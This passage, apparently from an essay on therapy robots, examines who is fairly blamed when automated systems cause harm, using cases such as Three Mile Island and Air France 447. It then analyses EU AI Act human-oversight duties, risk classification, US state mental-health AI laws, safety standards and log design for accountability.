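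One of Elish's two main cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Operators shut off pumps that would have cooled the reactor, and early headlines blamed human error. But the control room had no direct indicator of the cooling water level in the steam generator. The operators had to infer it from another tank, and they misjudged it because that tank stayed full.

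The other is Air France Flight 447, which crashed in 2009 and killed 228 people. Ice blocked the airspeed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and a pilot raised the nose when he should have lowered it. The nose eventually rose so far that the computer treated its readings as invalid and stopped the stall warning. Whenever a pilot then correctly lowered the nose, the readings became valid again and the warning returned. American news reports concentrated on the pilots. Elish adds that an autopilot meets its certification standard as long as it gives the pilot a specified time to take over, whether or not pilots can use that time. A robot with a two-second veto window could pass a similar test even if two seconds were too short to use.

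Elish also discusses a self-driving Uber car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. The software had misclassified the pedestrian, and the Volvo's own automatic braking was off while Uber's system was driving. Prosecutors found no basis for charging the company. The safety driver, who had been looking down, pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

None of this shows that the humans were blameless, and Elish doesn't argue that they were. The article is about how Americans perceive blame, not legal liability, and a few famous accidents can't show how common the pattern is. It also includes a counterexample from medicine. In the 1980s, a radiotherapy machine called the Therac-25 gave six patients massive overdoses while indicating to its operators that it had not delivered the dose. The manufacturer took the blame in lawsuits and the press. Elish points out that the facts took months of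 inquiry to emerge, and that the operators could learn of the fault only from patients who felt pain.

A therapist with a live display of the robot's proposals is easier to blame than one without a display, even if they had no time to read it. A manufacturer could therefore protect itself cheaply by adding warnings to the screen. At home, the wife is the most likely crumple zone, because an investigator can easily write "the caregiver did not stop the session" and end the inquiry there.

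### When it is fair for the therapist to answer

Clinicians can reply that they have always been responsible for their tools and assistants. A physiotherapist is responsible if she gives a patient too strong a resistance band. If she leaves a session to an assistant, she is responsible for making sure the assistant is competent to run it and has clear instructions. This benefits patients because they have one named person to complain to. Otherwise, the clinic and the manufacturer could blame each other and leave an injured patient's complaint unresolved.

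The therapist is responsible for deciding to use a robot with this patient, writing the plan and choosing what to delegate, but not necessarily for everything the robot says. If a well-instructed human assistant ignores a patient's wince, the assistant is partly to blame. A robot can't be blamed, so its share of the responsibility has to fall to someone else, and the people who designed, sold and configured it usually had more control over its behaviour than the therapist did.

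It is fair to hold a therapist responsible for a robot's action if they had enough time, information, training and power to stop it. A clinic can test whether therapists have enough time by planting errors. If trained therapists catch only six in ten with a three-second window, the clinic has evidence that the window is too short, and it shouldn't discipline whoever misses the next one. Therapists also need to know what the robot measured and what it can't measure, and their training has to include practice at stopping the robot as well as starting it. They have the power to stop it only if nobody penalises them for doing so, and a manager who complains that overrides slow down the schedule weakens that power.

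| What went wrong | Who should answer first |
|---|---|
| The therapist had ten seconds and a clear warning, and let the action through | The therapist |
| The plan allowed nine lifts for a shoulder that could bear six | The physiotherapist |
| The veto window was too short for anyone to use | Whoever set its length |
| The leaflet promised that the robot would notice pain, and it can't | The manufacturer |
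| The leaflet gave a warning, but nobody showed it to the wife | The clinic |

These are moral judgements, and a court may divide the blame differently. EU law is moving away from blaming the person nearest the robot. A 2024 product liability directive, which covers products sold after 9 December 2026, treats software as a product and counts medically recognised psychological harm as damage. An injured patient has to show that the robot was defective and caused the harm, but not that the manufacturer was careless.

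### What the EU requires of human oversight

Most of the duties in the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, concern "high-risk" systems. Article 14 requires human oversight of these systems. The table applies the article's current text, from the European Commission's *Article 14*, to the stroke coach, assuming for now that it counts as high-risk.

| Article 14 | What it would mean in the kitchen |
|---|---|
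| Paragraph 1: people can oversee the system effectively while it is in use | Someone can notice trouble and step in during the session; a weekly review alone probably isn't enough |
| Paragraph 2: oversight aims to reduce risks, including from foreseeable misuse | The design allows for a man who tries a tenth lift or starts without his wife |
| Paragraph 3: measures fit the risk, the autonomy and the setting, and come from the provider, the deployer or both | The manufacturer builds in the limit on lifts; the clinic arranges for someone to be on call |
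| Paragraph 4(a): overseers understand what the system can and can't do | The wife knows that it counts lifts well and doesn't notice pain |
| Paragraph 4(b): they stay aware of automation bias | She has practised with a session in which the robot missed something |
| Paragraph 4(c): they can interpret its output | "Good lift" means that the cup reached the shelf, not that the shoulder is fine |
| Paragraph 4(d): they can decide not to use it, or override or reverse its output | She can skip a day; the physiotherapist can undo a change of exercise |
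| Paragraph 4(e): they can interrupt it, and it halts in a safe state | The robot stops the set and tells him to put the cup down |

A fifth paragraph requires two people to confirm a result, but it concerns the remote identification of people from their bodies or faces and doesn't affect therapy.

Article 14 requires oversight "commensurate with the risks", and overseers need each ability only "as appropriate and proportionate", so a human doesn't have to approve every action. A firm limit on lifts, a stop button and someone on call could satisfy it. Its duties are mainly about design and fall on the provider, who must build a system that people can oversee. It doesn't make overseers answerable for whatever they fail to stop.

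The deployer, here the clinic, must separately assign oversight to people with competence, training and authority, according to *Human Oversight (Article 14 EU AI Act)*, a guide for companies. The Act doesn't treat someone using AI privately at home as a deployer, so the wife doesn't take on the clinic's duties when she switches the robot on. If the clinic relies on her as the overseer, it should have to train her first.

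### Which therapy robots count as high-risk

A robot can be classed as high-risk through product law or because of what its software infers about people. Under the first route, set out in the European Commission's *Article 6*, the AI must be a regulated product or a safety component of one, and that product must require assessment by an outside body.

Whether the stroke coach is high-risk depends mostly on whether it is a medical device. According to MDCG (2025), guidance from the EU's coordination group for medical devices, AI in devices of class IIa and above is high-risk, while AI in ordinary class I devices is not. Software that informs treatment decisions usually falls in class IIa or higher, so a coach that adjusts a patient's exercises is probably high-risk. A device that a hospital makes for its own use under the in-house rules is not. The same robot could therefore be high-risk if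 a company sells it but not if a university hospital builds it, even though the risk to the patient's shoulder is the same.

Fosch-Villaronga and Albo-Canals (2019), in *"I'll take care of you," said the robot*, note that it is often unclear whether a robot used in therapy is a toy or a medical device. Some engineers may avoid the medical label to get to market sooner, while others may want it so that insurers will pay. The classification depends on the robot's intended purpose, and a product with both a medical and a non-medical purpose has to meet both sets of rules.

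If the drum robot is a toy, its AI matters under this route mainly when it affects safety. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) give music recommendation software in a connected toy as an example of something that is not a safety component. Software is a safety component if its purpose is to prevent harm, or if its failure would endanger someone's health. The draft counts psychological trauma as harm to health if it significantly affects a person's ability to carry out ordinary activities. If a girl cries for ten minutes after a loud cheer, her distress would fall well short of that.

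Fewer of the AI Act's articles now apply to a robot that counts only as machinery. *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* explains that a 2026 amendment moved machinery to a different part of the Act's list of product laws. The European Commission says that only a handful of the Act's articles apply to products in that part, and Article 14 isn't among them.

The second route covers emotion recognition, which the Act lists as high-risk whatever the product. Emotion recognition means inferring emotions or intentions from biometric data such as a face or voice, so DREAM's expression-reading software would fit the definition. The Act's introductory recitals exclude physical states such as pain and fatigue. The rule therefore covers a robot that uses a camera to detect frustration, but not one that only looks for a wince as a sign of pain.

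The Act bans emotion recognition in schools and workplaces, except for medical or safety reasons. Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines on prohibited practices, the medical exception covers therapeutic use of certified medical devices but not general monitoring of wellbeing. A therapist could probably use a certified robot that reads emotions to treat a child at school, but a teacher couldn't leave the same software running to monitor how pupils feel in class. DREAM's simplified version for schools suggests that a robot can do without such software if the therapist makes more of the decisions.

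### Which duties apply now

The amendment, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), also postponed the high-risk duties. According to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, they start on 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as emotion recognition, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. So the stroke coach will not have to meet Article 14 for about another 20 months. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* adds that the amendment clarified a grace period for systems already on the market. In general, these systems are exempt unless their design changes significantly, so some clinics may be using exempt robots into the 2030s.

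The AI Act's ban on emotion recognition in schools has applied since February 2025. Its transparency rules have applied since 2 August 2026, so a clinic that uses emotion recognition must now inform the people it analyses. Medical device law and data protection law apply regardless of the AI Act's timetable.

### The United States

The United States has no single law equivalent to the AI Act, and states have gone furthest in regulating AI in mental health. Illinois passed its Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act in August 2025. Licensed professionals may use AI for administrative and supplementary work, but may not let it make independent therapeutic decisions, interact with clients in therapeutic communication, or detect emotions or mental states. AI may draft treatment plans only if the professional reviews and approves them. Each violation carries a fine of up to 10,000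 dollars.

The Illinois law allows an AI to write a treatment plan if a human approves it, but it doesn't allow an AI to talk to the client, even if a therapist can override what it says. If the law covers the drum game, a therapist who vetoed every bad sentence would still break it, because the AI would be communicating with the child. A robot that spoke only the words of a hidden human operator would not raise the same problem.

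The law covers services that diagnose, treat or improve mental or behavioural health. Arm exercises after a stroke and most speech therapy seem to fall outside it, since its list of professionals includes neither physiotherapists nor speech therapists. Occupational therapists aren't listed either, but some treat anxiety or depression, which brings their work closer to the law's definition. Behavioural therapy for autism is the hardest to classify. "Behavioral health" could well include it, and the list ends with a general clause for other professionals whom the state authorises to provide therapy. A psychologist might therefore be barred from using a drum robot that a speech therapist may use with the same child. The stroke coach could also come under the law if it began to counsel a depressed patient.

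Nevada and Utah set different limits in the same year. Nevada restricts mental and behavioural health providers to administrative uses of AI, and bars companies from offering AI meant to provide such care. Utah permits mental health chatbots but requires them to disclose that they aren't human, and restricts what companies can do with users' data. Both laws are about mental health, so they don't cover ordinary physical rehabilitation.

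The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the federal regulator of medical devices, decides whether a product is a device based on what the manufacturer intends it to do. A robot sold to treat the effects of a stroke is a device, while one sold for general fitness may not be. The FDA has no separate rules for socially assistive robots. Under its software policy, it doesn't intend to enforce its device requirements on some products, such as video games that motivate patients to do physiotherapy at home. A simple exercise coach might be treated the same way, but a robot that changes the treatment in response to symptoms has a weaker case for this.

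Federal law also exempts some software that advises clinicians, if they can independently review the basis for its advice. This is close to the condition that therapists need information before they can fairly be held responsible for a decision. The exemption doesn't cover advice to patients or caregivers, or software that analyses medical images or signals, so it probably wouldn't apply to a robot that watches a patient's movements and coaches him directly.

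### Safety standards and the missing stop button

Technical standards are more specific than laws, but they fit these robots badly. The 2014 edition of ISO 13482 set safety requirements for personal care robots, covering hazards such as the robot's shape, motion and power supply. It excluded toys and medical devices, the two categories therapy robots most often fall into. ISO's revision extends the standard to service robots in general. A separate standard for rehabilitation robots, IEC 80601-2-78, covers machines that physically move or support the patient, so a robot that only talks to a stroke patient can fall outside both standards.

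IEC 60601-4-1, a technical report from 2017, deals more directly with who decides. It covers medical electrical equipment with a degree of autonomy, and describes that degree through four functions: monitoring the situation, generating options, selecting one and carrying it out. For the stroke coach, a manufacturer could state that the robot performs all four when choosing its next sentence, but only monitors and proposes when a harder exercise is being considered. The report is only guidance, and it doesn't specify which human should perform the remaining functions.

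Eduard Fosch-Villaronga and Jordi Albo-Canals raised a more basic objection in their paper for the *Proceedings of the Workshop on Social Robots in Therapy*. Regulators like emergency stops, but no "protective stop (or red button)" exists for cognitive processes or data collection. Switching off the robot doesn't end any fear it has caused the girl or retrieve any of her words it has already sent to a remote server.

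The objection is right about psychological effects, and it exposes a gap in Article 14, which requires the system to halt "in a safe state". For a machine that moves, this usually means standing still, but sudden silence may be one of the worst responses from a robot that has just heard a patient say he wants to die. The manufacturer has to design in advance how the robot will end the conversation and how a human will take over.

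It is less convincing about data. A physical switch can cut off the microphone, and European data protection law gives people a right, with exceptions, to have their data deleted. Neither remedy helps much if nobody knows where the data went. Fosch-Villaronga and Albo-Canals give the example of Hello Barbie, a talking doll that shared children's speech with a speech-recognition company. The doll's terms disclaimed responsibility for that company's compliance with data protection law. A clinic should find out before the first session which companies receive a patient's speech, because pressing a stop button afterwards may be too late.

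### Records that show who decided what

Suppose the only evidence in an inquiry into the man's sore shoulder is the log line "10:14:34, robot said 'two more'." This line doesn't show whether the physiotherapist chose the words, approved them, or never saw them. A useful log would record the following.

| Record | What an inquiry could learn from it |
|---|---|
| The robot's proposal and the options ranked below it | Whether a question about pain was among them |
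| When the proposal appeared and when the veto window closed | Whether anyone had a fair chance to object |
| The response: approved, replaced, cancelled or none | Whether a human made the choice |
| Who was signed in, and on which device | Whether the supervisor was the therapist, the wife or nobody |
| Sensor readings and faults | What the software could have detected |
| Versions of the software, language model, plan and rules | Whether a recent change explains the action |
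| Alerts, and when someone answered them | Whether help was available |

Non-responses need their own category in the log, as they do when a robot learns from corrections. If the log shows that "two more" appeared at 10:14:31, that the window closed three seconds later without a response, and that nobody had touched the tablet since 10:09, an override was possible in theory but not in practice. If it shows that the physiotherapist tapped "approve" at 10:14:33, she took part in the decision. Recording both cases as "accepted" would hide the most important fact, which is whether anyone took part in the decision.

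Version numbers would let investigators rerun the old software on the same readings and see whether the update caused the proposal. This may not work with a language model in the cloud, because its provider can withdraw the old version and the same prompt can produce different replies. The log therefore has to include the robot's exact words.

The AI Act will require high-risk systems to log events automatically, and deployers to keep the logs for at least six months. That is short, since an injury may lead to a claim years later. Keeping a text log for longer would take little storage, because a session of 200 proposals at two kilobytes each takes up only 400 kilobytes. Full video of every session, however, would expose far more of the family's life than an inquiry needs. The clinic could keep the text log for several years and, with the patient's consent, save video only from the minute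 around an alert or injury.

The clinic should also hold its own copy of the records, because the manufacturer may be a party to the dispute. The clinic can demand a copy in the purchase contract. Fosch-Villaronga and Albo-Canals suggest using contracts between robot producers and healthcare institutions to make voluntary codes binding, and the same contracts could also cover record-keeping.

A detailed log can cause the therapist to be blamed unfairly if it covers only her actions. Investigators would have a timestamp for every tap she missed, but no record of the manager who gave her two robots to watch or the engineer who shortened the time she had to veto a robot's action. The log should also include those decisions, with dates, names and the test results that the manufacturer and the clinic had when they made them.
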